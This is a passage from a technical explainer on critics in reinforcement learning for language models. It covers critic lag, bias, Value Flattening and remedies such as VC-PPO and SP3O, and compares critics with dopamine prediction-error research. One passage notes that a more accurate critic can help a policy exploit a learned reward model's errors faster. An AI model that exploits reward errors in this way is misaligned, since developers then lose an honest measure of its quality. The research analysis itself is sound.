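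Ordinary iterative DPO peaked in the second round and declined in the third, as judged by GPT-4.1-nano. The gold model labelled new responses in every round, so a lack of labels on current responses cannot explain the decline. The flipped labels, the moving reference or differences between the gold model and the judge could each have contributed.

With the averaged reference model, the final policy's responses beat the starting model's 68.4% of the time. The win rate was 63.0% when the learned weights could collapse onto a single earlier policy, and 64.8% when the added term made the weights almost equal. So a mixture that favours some policies worked best. The method still cannot correct an error that every earlier policy shares.

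*ProRL* (2025), a method for long reinforcement learning runs on reasoning tasks, also resets its reference policy during training. However, its rewards are mostly rule-based, so they do not become less accurate as the policy changes. With a learned reward, each reset allows the policy to move further from the responses people labelled. ProRL's success with resets is therefore weak evidence that they are safe in RLHF, unless the developer also collects new labels as the policy changes.

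## How the value function goes wrong during training

The critic's target changes whenever the policy does, as the blue-sky example showed, so even a perfectly accurate critic becomes slightly inaccurate after a policy update.

A critic can lag, which means that it predicts the reward of an earlier policy. It can be biased, which means that its forecasts are consistently too high or too low for some kind of partial response. It can also lose resolution, so that it gets the average for a response about right but misses changes within the response. The table shows invented forecasts for a solution in which the second step is decisive. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the true value is the policy's chance of success:

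| | Prompt | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Lagging critic | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Biased critic | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Critic without resolution | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Most of the measurements below come from tasks with checkable answers. When the reward comes from a learned reward model instead, the critic is trained to predict that model's score, including its errors. So late in the A/B/C example, a perfect critic would predict 2.50, although the mean true reward is 0.70.

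### Lag behind the current policy

If the software alternates between sampling and training, the critic is only a few updates behind. Many newer systems sample and train at the same time, so that short responses do not have to wait for long ones. In this asynchronous training, the responses may come from a policy that is several updates old.

*BRACE* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows that a critic trained on responses from an old policy learns that policy's value. With no discounting and λ = 1, the critic's target at every token is the final reward, so minimizing squared error teaches it to predict the average reward of the old policy's responses. Training on more of these responses would only make that prediction more accurate, without correcting it for the current policy. The gap between the two policies' values was largest near the start of a response, where the most text remains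 for them to write differently.

In a mathematics run with responses about five updates old, the average rewards of the current and old policies differed by 0.06 to 0.08 after step 170. With the BRACE correction, the difference stayed near 0.02. This shows that the two policies were closer in average reward, but it doesn't measure the critic's accuracy because it leaves out the critic's forecasts. A more direct test, on a search task, compared the critic's average forecast with the current policy's average reward. The error was about 0.07 with BRACE and 0.08 to 0.10 with the other methods, a much smaller improvement.

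BRACE corrects the critic's targets with importance weights, the probability ratios that Ackermann and colleagues used for old comparisons. Each ratio is capped at 1, so over a long response their product shrinks towards zero and removes the final reward from the target. BRACE therefore multiplies the ratios over at most 100 tokens and uses the actual final reward beyond that. On BrowseComp-Plus, which tests research with a search tool, BRACE reached 26.9% accuracy, compared with 24.5% for the best rival method and 20.6% for PPO.

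When λ = 1, lag in the value function can by itself do only limited harm to the policy, because it adds noise to the update but no bias. The noise can still matter in a small batch, and it can change which tokens PPO clips.

A simpler remedy is to train the critic faster than the policy. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, gave the critic two updates for each policy update. They tracked its explained variance:

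explained variance = 1 − Var(R − V)/Var(R)

Explained variance measures how well the value function forecasts the final reward. It is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for a constant forecast. After about 400 steps, it was clearly higher with two updates than with one. The policy's accuracy was also higher with two updates, at 74.8% compared with 69.8% on BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition problems, and 97.3% compared with 95.0% on AIME 2025. Hou and colleagues report no repeat training runs, so part of the difference could be chance.

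The critic's learning rate can have an even larger effect. In exploratory runs for *T1* (2026), a project that trained agents to use a computer terminal, the critic's explained variance was −39 when its learning rate was 10 times the policy's. This means the variance of its errors was 40 times that of the rewards, far worse than if it had always predicted the same value. Explained variance rose to 0.11 when the critic's learning rate was 20 times the policy's.

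Explained variance is easy to monitor but misses some faults. If every forecast is 0.3 too low, the variance of the errors does not change, so neither does explained variance. All tokens in a response also share the same final reward, so a critic that gives the whole response one good forecast can score well without tracking how the expected reward changes from step to step. When λ is below 1, the critic's usual target also contains its own earlier forecasts. In an experiment in *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026), explained variance against that target quickly approached 1 while policy training remained unstable. Developers should therefore calculate explained variance against the rewards the policy received.

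### A critic that starts from a reward model

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, studied runs in which PPO made a reasoning model worse from the start. Its responses became much shorter and its accuracy fell. They trace the failure to the common practice of initialising the critic from a reward model:

1. A reward model learns to score finished responses. It tends to give lower scores to partial ones, especially short ones, because they are incomplete.
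2. A critic copied from it therefore gives forecasts that rise along a response even when the chance of success stays the same.
3. Each rise counts as a positive temporal-difference error, and GAE adds up the errors from each token onwards. Early tokens get the most undeserved credit.
4. The policy learns to favour early tokens, and its responses become shorter.

Suppose a four-part response is certain to succeed, so the correct advantages are all zero. If the critic predicts 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 before the four parts, the estimated advantages with λ = 0.95 are 0.57, 0.39, 0.20 and 0.10.

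The fourth step of the explanation is incomplete, because responses become shorter only if the advantages favour ending the response over continuing it. If every possible next token gets the same undeserved credit, the effects cancel on average, because the policy cannot make all of them more likely.

With a λ of 0.95, an inaccurate critic can teach the policy to stop early even when continuing is better. At 100 tokens before the end of a response, the final reward has only 0.95^100, or 0.6%, of its full weight, so the advantage depends almost entirely on the critic's forecasts. Suppose the policy has a 50% chance of success if it answers now and a 60% chance if it reasons for another 100 tokens, but the critic forecasts 0.3 for every unfinished response. The estimated return from continuing is about 0.994 × 0.3 + 0.006 × 0.6 = 0.30. Answering now gives the actual reward, which averages 0.50,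 so the policy learns to do that instead.

Yuan and colleagues' method, Value-Calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), makes two changes to PPO. It adds value pretraining, which trains the critic to predict the final rewards of a frozen policy's responses. It also uses decoupled GAE, with λ = 1 for the critic's targets and a lower λ for the policy's advantages. The critic then receives the full final reward at every token, while the policy update keeps some of the noise reduction from a lower λ.

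They trained Qwen2.5-32B with rewards from an answer checker and tested it on AIME 2024:

| Method | Maximum context | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 8,000 tokens | 5.6% |
| GRPO | 8,000 tokens | 35.8% |
| VC-PPO without decoupled GAE | 8,000 tokens | 29.4% |
| VC-PPO | 8,000 tokens | 41.9% |
| GRPO | 16,000 tokens | 38.9% |
| VC-PPO | 16,000 tokens | 48.8% |

The paper's introduction reports a rise from 5.6% to 49.0%, but this compares PPO at the shorter context length with VC-PPO at the longer one. With both at the shorter length, VC-PPO scores 41.9%. That is still a large gain, though the PPO baseline had collapsed.

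With value pretraining, the collapse in response length disappeared, but accuracy depended on how long the pretraining lasted. After 100 steps of policy training, accuracy was 20.6% with 50 steps of value pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the value function overfits if pretraining lasts too long.

The ablation of decoupled GAE is harder to interpret. In a separate test of the policy's λ, with the critic's λ fixed at 1, accuracy was 34.3% at 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. The result at λ = 1 matches the one without decoupled GAE on three of the four reported measures, so both results may come from a single run with λ = 1 for the policy and the critic. In that case, the ablation shows that the policy benefits from a lower λ, but not that the critic needs a higher one.

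### Can any value function be used without adding bias?

Yuan and colleagues also claim that the policy update can use any value function without adding bias. They write the advantage as a weighted average of estimated returns, minus the forecast V(s_t) at the current token. Subtracting V(s_t) adds no bias because it does not depend on which token the policy writes next.

However, every estimated return that stops before the end of the response includes a later forecast, which does depend on the next token. If e(s) is the critic's error at s, and there is no discounting, the average error in the advantage is

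(1 − λ) · [e(s_{t+1}) + λe(s_{t+2}) + λ²e(s_{t+3}) + …] − e(s_t)

where the sum ends with the last unfinished response. The final term cancels in the average policy update, but the terms in brackets cancel only if they are equal for all next tokens. In the example of stopping early, they lower the estimate for continuing by 0.30 and do not affect the estimate for stopping. The claim therefore holds if λ = 1 or the later forecasts are right, but not for an arbitrary value function.

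Qi and colleagues raised the same objection and tested it. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, so a sound method should approach 100% accuracy on them. They replaced PPO's limit on probability ratios with a limit on the change in probability itself. Training was then stable with λ = 1 but unstable with λ = 0.99. The critic was predicting values outside the possible range of 0 to 1, and restricting its output to that range made training with λ = 0.99 stable. This is good evidence that the lower λ had let the critic's errors reach the policy.

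In the same setting, training the critic on the final reward instead of a target with λ = 0.99 made learning faster and more stable. This result supports decoupled GAE more directly than Yuan and colleagues' ablation does.

A λ slightly below 1 can still be worth its bias, as Yuan and colleagues' accuracies show. Qi and colleagues got their best compromise from a λ that depends on the response's length L:

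λ = 1 − 1/(αL)

With α = 0.4, a 1,000-token response has a λ of 0.9975. The final reward keeps about e^(−1/α), or 8%, of its weight at the first token, regardless of the response's length. Hou and colleagues used α = 1.5, which preserves about 51%.

### Truncated responses and noisy prompts

Selecting which responses to train on can also bias a critic. Developers often exclude responses that reach the length limit, because an unfinished answer gets a poor reward even if its reasoning was sound. *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of excluding these responses from the critic's training data.

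Suppose the policy finishes half of its responses. The finished responses get an average reward of 0.8, and the rest get 0. The true value at the prompt is 0.4, so a typical finished response should have an advantage of 0.4. A critic trained only on finished responses predicts 0.8, which reduces that advantage to zero. Training then no longer reinforces finishing. In Zhou and colleagues' coding run, the average reward of finished responses rose while the share of truncated responses approached 100%.

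Keeping truncated responses in the critic's training data, while excluding them from the policy's, worked better than excluding them from both or from neither. But the reward still dropped near step 160. Zhou and colleagues identified another cause of instability in the size of the critic's gradient. For a given prompt, the average squared gradient is proportional to

(forecast − average reward)² + variance of the reward

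The critic's expected squared loss on a prompt is its squared forecast error plus the variance of the rewards. If the forecast is off by 0.1 on two prompts whose rewards have standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.5, the losses are 0.0125 and 0.26, so the noisier prompt contributes about 21 times as much even though the forecast errors are equal. As the critic improves, the noise makes up more of the gradient. EasyPPO divides each prompt's loss by the standard deviation of its rewards and uses smaller critic batches, so that gradient clipping confines an outlier's effect to fewer responses. With one run per method and task, its best validation scores were higher than PPO's by a relative 14.9% on coding, 2.3% on AIME 2024 and 9.5% on search.

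### Checking the critic with Monte Carlo values

The final reward shows whether a response succeeded, but not how likely success was at each step. A Monte Carlo check estimates that probability by sampling many completions of the same partial response from the current policy. Park and colleagues did this for process reward models.

In an early check of this kind, *VinePPO* (2024) used 256 completions per reasoning step. The accuracy of PPO's critic gradually rose to 65%, but its ranking of alternative next steps stayed near chance for most of the run. The critic's errors were larger towards the end of a response. The gap that Zhao and colleagues measured between old and current policies follows the opposite pattern, so lag is unlikely to be the main cause. *VinePPO* suggests that the critic memorises early steps, which resemble its training data, and generalises poorly to the more varied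 later ones.

*Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) calls this loss of resolution Value Flattening. The researchers checked 64 responses at 19 intermediate positions each, with 128 to 256 completions per position. That takes at least 155,000 completions for one checkpoint, so running the check at every training step would be impractical.

The Monte Carlo values often jumped between neighbouring positions while the critic's forecasts barely moved. As training continued, PPO's critic became better at telling successful responses from failed ones, but a smaller share of the variation in its forecasts came from differences within responses. Its overall accuracy could therefore improve while it became less useful for giving credit to individual steps. The forecasts also became flatter in FrozenLake, a simulated grid game, when Li and colleagues enlarged the grid without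 changing the training settings.

*TPPO* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) measured how often PPO's critic correctly predicted whether the value would rise or fall between two positions. Its accuracy fell from 50.3% at the first checkpoint to 45.9% at the last, while guessing would give 50%. Noise in the Monte Carlo values pulls accuracy towards 50%, so it cannot explain a figure below 50%. The two papers share six authors, so *TPPO* does not independently confirm Value Flattening.

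### Why the forecasts become flat

Li and colleagues give two explanations. The first concerns the critic's loss. With λ = 1, the target at every token of a response is the same final reward R, and the average squared error splits into two parts:

average of (v_t − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + average of (v_t − v̄)²

Here v_t is the forecast at token t and v̄ is the average forecast for the response. If R is 1 and the forecasts at four positions are 0.2, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, the average is 0.55. The loss is 0.325, which is the squared error of the average (0.2025) plus the variance of the forecasts (0.1225). Changing all four forecasts to 0.55 would remove the variance and lower the loss to 0.2025. Li and colleagues call the variance term an implicit variance penalty.

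This penalty cannot explain flattening by itself, because the critic trains on many responses. Suppose 0.2, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9 are the true chances of success. At the first two positions, 80% of completions fail, and those failures push the forecast down as the successes push it up. For a true value q, the expected loss is

(v − q)² + q(1 − q)

The average loss is lowest at v = q. Over many completions from each of the four positions, the flat forecast of 0.55 has an average loss 0.1225 higher than the true values do. A sufficiently flexible critic would therefore still learn the jump, given enough data.

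Something must therefore keep the critic from reaching this minimum, and Li and colleagues' second explanation could account for it. Neighbouring partial responses differ by only one token, and the critic represents them in nearly the same way. The gradients from thousands of tokens therefore point in similar directions and strongly push all the forecasts towards the response's outcome. The critic may learn which responses tend to succeed long before it learns which steps made them succeed or fail. The measured gradients were similar, though less so for tokens further apart, but this does not prove that this similarity caused the flattening.

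With λ = 1, a critic that predicts the same value at every token in a response gives every token the same advantage, R minus that value, much as GRPO does. The developer therefore trains a critic without getting its main benefit, separate credit for each step.

### Training the critic on fewer positions

Li and colleagues' remedy, sparse PPO (SP3O), applies the critic's loss at only three positions, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through a response. Responses of at least 6,144 tokens have an additional position at 95%. The critic still forecasts a value at every token, and policy training does not change. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks and on six other reasoning benchmarks:

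| Model | Benchmarks | PPO | GRPO | SP3O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Mathematics | 37.6% | 39.3% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Other reasoning | 52.0% | 56.4% | 59.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Mathematics | 48.5% | 47.9% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Other reasoning | 64.4% | 64.9% | 66.4% |

SP3O scored about 8 points higher than PPO in mathematics with the smaller model but only 2 points higher with the larger one. The critic's squared error within responses fell by 36% at the 30% mark of the response, 11% at the 60% mark and 21% at the 90% mark. SP3O trains the critic at these positions, so the figures do not measure how much its forecasts improved elsewhere.

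The choice of positions mattered more than their number. Three random positions gave 36.6% on the mathematics benchmarks, slightly below ordinary PPO, while fixed positions at 20%, 50% and 80% gave 44.7%. If the variance penalty were the main cause of the gain, random positions should have helped too, because they reduce the number of penalised forecasts just as much. If the software draws the positions uniformly for each response, the expected loss is the same as with every token, apart from the weighting of long responses. This suggests that the gain came from the spacing of the positions or from coverage of late ones. Removing the position at 95% lowered accuracy from 45.6% to 44.1% and raised the rate of repetitive responses from 1.1% to 18.3%.

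*TPPO* keeps the loss at every token but changes how the critic calculates its forecasts. By Bayes' rule, each new token multiplies the odds of success by the token's probability in successful completions divided by its probability in failed ones. If the chance of success is 50% and the next token is three times as likely in a successful completion, the chance rises to 75%. Taking logarithms turns these multiplications into additions, so Wang and colleagues have the critic output a change at each token and sum the changes to get the value.

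This raised average mathematics accuracy from 34.6% to 41.6% for Qwen3-4B-Base and from 37.5% to 45.9% for Qwen3-8B-Base. But with the policy held fixed, the critic predicted the direction of value changes correctly only 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for an ordinary critic trained with the same loss. This difference may be too small to explain the policy's whole gain. *TPPO* also keeps forecasts between 0 and 1. Qi and colleagues found this helpful on its own, though Wang and colleagues got a smaller gain when they added such a limit to ordinary PPO.

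### Loss of plasticity and critic resets

A network trained for a long time on changing targets can become worse at learning new ones, a problem called loss of plasticity. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin et al., 2022) found that agents can overfit to their earliest experience and then learn poorly from later data. Periodically resetting part of the network while keeping the stored experience improved results in games and simulated control tasks. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare et al., 2024) found that networks trained with standard methods on long sequences of tasks gradually lost their ability to learn. Reinitialising a few little-used units throughout training preserved that ability.

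A language-model critic seems exposed to the same problem because its target keeps changing. A critic that merely lags can look like one that has lost plasticity, since both make outdated predictions. To tell them apart, a developer could freeze the policy late in a run and train two critics on its responses, the old one and one newly initialised from the pretrained model. The old critic should catch up quickly if it merely lags, but learn more slowly than the new one or end with a higher error if it has lost plasticity. Hou, Li and Yuan and their colleagues do not report this test.

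The indirect evidence shows little sign that the critic loses plasticity. In Hou and colleagues' runs, a second update per step made the critic more accurate even after 400 steps, so it could still learn. Li and colleagues' critic gave values that varied less and less within each response, but it kept improving at telling responses apart, and they reduced the flattening without a reset. When Ackermann and colleagues reset the critic and the optimiser while keeping the same reward model, the policy's win rate barely changed.

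These runs may be too short to show the effect. Qi and colleagues trained for 1,500 iterations with four updates each, for a total of 6,000, far fewer than many game-playing agents receive. Language-model critics also start from pretrained networks, so results from networks with random initial weights may not apply to them.

A reset also has a drawback, because the new critic's predictions add noise to the policy update, or bias if λ is below 1, until it has learned to predict rewards. Restoring the critic saved after value pretraining avoids random predictions, but that critic predicts the rewards of the starting policy. A developer who resets the critic should therefore pause policy updates until it has trained on current responses. The clearest reason to reset is still that the reward model has been retrained and now scores on a different scale.

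### Training without a critic

Dropping the critic removes all of these faults and roughly halves the memory needed for trained parameters. However, GRPO and RLOO replace the critic with a group average, which is noisy. If half of the policy's responses are correct, the average reward has a standard error of 0.18 for eight responses and 0.125 for 16.

In asynchronous training, a group also can't be used until its slowest response finishes, and by then the others may be several updates old. Some tasks, such as a live conversation with a user, allow only one attempt, so there is no group to average.

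A running average of past rewards needs only one response per prompt, but it lags when rewards change. Hou and colleagues tested a baseline that averaged the last eight rewards for each prompt. Accuracy with this baseline was 79.8% on AIME 2025 and 55.3% on BeyondAIME, compared with 97.3% and 74.8% with their critic. In another experiment, they switched a language-model judge to rewarding a different writing style during the run, and a running average over the last 128 rewards recovered more slowly than the critic. If the average reward suddenly fell from 0.8 to 0.2, the 128-reward average would still be 0.5 after 64 new responses.

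*FlashREINFORCE* (2026) argues that asynchronous training with one response per prompt can work without a critic. The method normalises each response's contribution to the update so that long failed responses do not dominate it. It is simpler to use because the developer has no critic to train and no group size or clipping range to set. Like GRPO, it does not learn to estimate which step changed the outcome.

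A good critic can be worth training. Hou and colleagues' method scored 74.8% on BeyondAIME, compared with 70.8% for GRPO with the same clipping method. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software issues, the scores were 29.8% and 27.0%. Qi and colleagues sampled one response per prompt and matched or exceeded a group method that sampled 16, with the same total number of responses. But in Li and colleagues' experiments with the 4-billion-parameter model, ordinary PPO did worse than GRPO, and only the method with the improved critic did better.

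In these comparisons, a critic has an advantage mainly when responses are long and take a lot of compute to generate. Responses in ordinary RLHF are often shorter, so sampling a group of them takes less compute. Ordinary RLHF also gets its rewards from a learned model, and a more accurate critic can help the policy exploit that model's errors faster, because the critic identifies the tokens that raise the score whether or not they improve the response.

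## How far the comparison with value signals in the brain holds

Critics are trained with temporal-difference (TD) learning, a rule that Sutton and Barto introduced in the 1980s. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) traces the rule back to psychological models of animal conditioning. In the 1990s, neuroscientists used it to explain the activity of dopamine neurons, cells that influence learning by releasing the chemical dopamine in other parts of the brain. Experiments on the brain's value signals might therefore help explain how learned values fail in RLHF, provided that the parts of the two systems correspond.

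### Dopamine as a reward prediction error

Suppose a light always comes before a reward of 1, with no discounting. Before learning this, an animal always forecasts a reward of 0, so the prediction error when the reward arrives is 1. After learning, the forecast stays at 0 until the light comes on, because the animal cannot foresee the light, and then jumps to 1. The error at the reward is then 1 − 1 = 0. If the reward does not arrive, the error is −1.

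*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) showed that 55% to 80% of the dopamine neurons recorded in monkeys follow this pattern. They fired more after an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted one, and less when an expected reward did not come. A fully expected reward did not change their firing. The match with the formula is imperfect for negative errors. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* points out that a neuron's firing rate cannot fall below zero, so it has less room to signal that a reward was worse than expected than that it was better.

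Later experiments used blocking, an effect Leon Kamin had discovered in rats, to test whether the signal causes learning. If a light already predicts a reward, a tone presented with the light gains little value, because the reward no longer produces an error. Dudhabhate and Costa report that when Steinberg and colleagues stimulated rats' dopamine neurons in this situation, the rats did learn about the added cue. Inhibiting dopamine neurons had the effect of a negative error.

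Other findings do not fit the standard model. According to Dudhabhate and Costa, dopamine neurons respond when one reward replaces another of similar size, and dopamine supports learning even without a reward. Many dopamine neurons do not signal reward prediction errors. The pattern is clearest in those that project from the ventral tegmental area, in the midbrain, to the nucleus accumbens.

### The case for retrospective learning

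Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, reject the prediction-error account even for the nucleus accumbens. They propose that animals learn backwards from rewards. When a reward arrives, the animal works out which cues came before it more often than chance would explain. Dopamine signals whether an event is one whose causes are worth learning. The animal then infers what will follow a cue with Bayes' rule:

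P(reward follows cue) = P(cue came before reward) · P(reward)/P(cue)

"Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations" (Jeong et al., 2022) reports eleven experiments on mice that tested a model called ANCCR ("adjusted net contingency for causal relations") against TD learning. In one, mice that had never tasted sucrose received drops of it at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. If dopamine signals prediction errors, the dopamine response to sucrose should fall slightly as the mice come to expect sucrose in that setting, but it rose in every mouse. In another, mice had learned that sucrose followed a tone after 3 seconds, and the experimenters lengthened the delay to 9 seconds. Discounting should then lower the value of the tone, but the dopamine response to it did not change significantly. In a third, the experimenters suppressed dopamine from the second of two successive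 cues until the reward. Under the TD model they used, the mice should have learned nothing, but all of them learned.

These results count against particular TD models. Every TD model needs a set of states, the situations for which it makes forecasts, and nobody can observe which states a mouse uses. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that TD learning might fit their data with some unknown set of states.

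Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, argue that temporal-difference learning can explain dopamine signals if the model uses the right states. They taught mice that an odour led to water 75% of the time. For some mice, they then added water without warning on previously blank trials. These mice licked less in anticipation after the odour, and their dopamine response to it fell. Other mice received the same extra water, but a different odour preceded it. Their licking hardly changed, and their dopamine response fell less.

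The probability of water was 75% with the first odour and 50% without it in both groups, so a simple measure of contingency cannot explain the difference between them. The backward-looking measure cannot explain it either, because it was also the same for both. In TD learning, the error at an odour is the value after it minus the value just before it. Unannounced water raises the value just before the odour, so the error is smaller. This explanation works only if the model has states for the time between trials, and not every such model fits. One model assumed that the mice could time the whole task perfectly, and it wrongly predicted the same fall in both groups.

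The dispute continues. *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to changes in specific cue-reward contingencies* (Garr, Cheng and Jeong, 2024) favoured the retrospective model in rats. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026) then tested how mice forget. The mice first learned that each of two tones, A and B, led to sucrose half the time. One group then heard A without sucrose until they stopped responding to it. When A led to sucrose again, they relearned within a few trials, so they had kept the memory. A second group had the same unrewarded A trials mixed with rewarded B trials. These mice relearned A as slowly as they had first learned it, and 40% never relearned it.

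ANCCR predicts this difference because only a reward can update the memory of what comes before rewards. Each reward that follows B is evidence that A is not needed. A third group heard only A, without reward, for several days, and then only B, with reward on half the trials. This group also relearned A slowly, whereas models in which the mouse infers a new context during the unrewarded trials predict fast relearning. This result strongly supports ANCCR, although it comes from a preprint by the laboratory that developed the model.

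Licking may also be a poor measure of value. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* reports that anticipatory licking followed dopamine rather than value when experimenters added unannounced rewards. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* still treats the TD error as the standard account of dopamine and proposes a circuit that could compute it.

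The learning rule in RLHF is set in the code, so no result in mice can change what a critic computes. But the dispute matters when people draw conclusions about critics from findings about dopamine. For example, *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that mice learned more from each reward when rewards were further apart, so the number of rewards in a fixed period made no difference to how much they learned. A critic has no such rule, and normally learns more per hour if it gets twice as many samples per hour.

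### Which part corresponds to which

| In the brain | In RLHF | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine response | Temporal-difference error | The software computes the error exactly, while dopamine neurons vary and may signal other things |
| Learned value | Critic | The critic forecasts one number for one policy, while the brain may keep several values |
| Innate reward | Frozen reward model | Innate reward depends on the state of the body, and the reward model is itself learned |
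| Tendencies to act | Policy | The policy acts only by writing text |

The first two rows are the closest matches. *Dopamine and the Development of Executive Dysfunction in Autism Spectrum Disorders* equates dopamine firing with the formula that PPO uses and tentatively places the critic in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes. *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals* (Schultz, 2015) describes the dopamine response as a global signal to the striatum and the frontal cortex. PPO also uses one signal for both the policy and the critic when they have the same λ. The weighted sum of TD errors is then both the policy's advantage and the difference between the critic's target and its prediction.

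The comparison between the reward model and innate reward draws on the work of Steven Byrnes. His *Big picture of motivation* divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, and a Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The Learning Subsystem learns everything during the animal's lifetime. Genes mostly fix the Steering Subsystem, which produces innate reactions and drives. On this picture, a frozen reward model belongs with the Steering Subsystem, because both supply a standard that the learner cannot rewrite, and a critic belongs with the Learning Subsystem.

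Innate reward can also fail in the same way as a frozen reward model. Sweetness was a good sign of energy in food until people made sweeteners without calories, but the innate response to sweetness stayed the same.

But a reward model resembles the Learning Subsystem during its own training, and it becomes fixed, like innate reward, only because the developer stops updating it. Its errors therefore come from limited labels and distribution shift, whereas evolution shaped innate reward over many generations through its effects on survival and reproduction.

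A second objection is that standard RLHF gives the whole response a single score, while the brain may use many training signals. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, which is sympathetic to Byrnes, suggests that evolution built many specific cost functions to train different parts of the cortex. A third objection is that innate circuits, though fixed by genes, can reward the same thing differently as bodily needs change, as the salt experiments below show.

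### "Dopamine neurons" inside language models

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for value signals inside the language model itself. They trained a probe, a small network that reads the model's hidden state, to predict whether the model would answer a problem correctly. The probe predicted about as well using less than 1% of the hidden state's coordinates, and they call the coordinates in this subset "value neurons". They trained a second probe to predict how much each paragraph of a solution had changed the chance of success, and they call the coordinates it relied on "dopamine neurons".

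Setting the top 1% of value neurons in one early layer to zero lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH500 from 75.2% to 37.0%. Setting the same number of random coordinates to zero gave an accuracy of 77.0%. On two tests of factual recall, zeroing the value neurons changed accuracy by less than 4 points. So the value neurons matter for reasoning, but their role may be something other than representing value. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and note that the value neurons may overlap with coordinates that have unusually large activations.

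The name "dopamine neuron" implies more than the experiment tested. Part of the evidence that dopamine is a teaching signal is that stimulating dopamine neurons makes animals learn. A language model's parameters do not change while it answers a question, so activity in these coordinates cannot be a teaching signal and is closer to a running estimate of progress. The second probe was also trained only on paragraphs that changed the chance of success by more than 30 percentage points, so the results provide little evidence about smaller changes.

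### Rescaling to the range of rewards

A neuron can fire only so fast, but rewards differ greatly in size. In *Adaptive Coding of Reward Value by Dopamine Neurons*, Tobler, Fiorillo and Schultz (2005) showed monkeys cues that were each followed by one of two equally likely amounts of juice. Dopamine neurons responded about equally strongly to the larger amount whether the two amounts were close together or far apart. The neurons had adjusted to both the average amount and the spread.

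GRPO's normalisation uses the same arithmetic. If half the responses in a group score a and the other half score a higher number b, the mean is (a + b)/2 and the standard deviation is (b − a)/2, so the advantages are −1 and +1 whatever a and b are.

Padoa-Schioppa (2009), in *Range-adapting representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex*, found a similar adjustment in monkeys choosing between juices. The wider the range of values on offer, the less a neuron's firing changed for each unit of value. This makes small differences easier to detect when all the values are similar. Rustichini, Conen and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*, argue that this adjustment maximises the chooser's expected payoff when neurons respond roughly in proportion to value, as the recorded ones did.

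However, rescaled signals are hard to compare. Suppose a neuron for juice A raises its firing rate from 0 to 20 spikes per second as value rises from 0 to 2, and a neuron for juice B does the same as value rises from 0 to 10. An offer of A worth 1 then produces 10 spikes per second, and an offer of B worth 4 produces 8. A circuit that picked the higher rate would choose the worse offer, so some later stage has to correct for the ranges. GRPO's division also removes differences in scale between prompts, but GRPO has no later stage that restores them.

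Another difference is that cues showed the monkeys the possible amounts in advance, whereas GRPO estimates the spread from the scores it is about to rescale. One wrong score can therefore distort the other responses' advantages. If four of eight responses score 1 and four score 2, the advantages are −1 and +1. If the reward model mistakenly gives one of the better responses a score of 20, that response gets an advantage of 2.64. The other three good responses get −0.28 and the four weaker ones get −0.45, so the policy update now discourages those three good responses as well.

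The comparison holds for the arithmetic of rescaling but not for its purpose. Neurons rescale because their firing rates have a limited range. Software can represent very large and very small scores, and developers rescale them mainly to keep updates a similar size. Copying the brain's rescaling would not fix drift either, because rescaling the scores on a prompt leaves their order unchanged, even when that order is wrong.

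### Value that grows without limit

In addiction, the learned value of a drug seems to have drifted far from its true worth. *Addiction as a disorder of belief* explains why this is puzzling under the prediction-error account. Once an animal expects a reward, the dopamine response to it should fade and learning should stop, yet addictive drugs seem to keep their appeal.

Redish's 2004 model, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, assumes that a drug also raises dopamine directly, by an amount D that no forecast can cancel. Leaving out discounting, the error is

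δ = max(R + V(next) − V(now) + D, D)

where R is the ordinary reward. Because δ is never below D, every use raises the value of the situations that lead to the drug. The table compares this with two ordinary cases. In all three, the learning rate is 0.1, the forecast starts at 0 and nothing follows the reward:

| Visits | Reward of 2 | Reward of 2 plus a drug signal of 1 | Frozen score of 3 for a response worth 2 |
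|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.30 | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| 50 | 1.99 | 5.96 | 2.98 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 10.96 | 3.00 |

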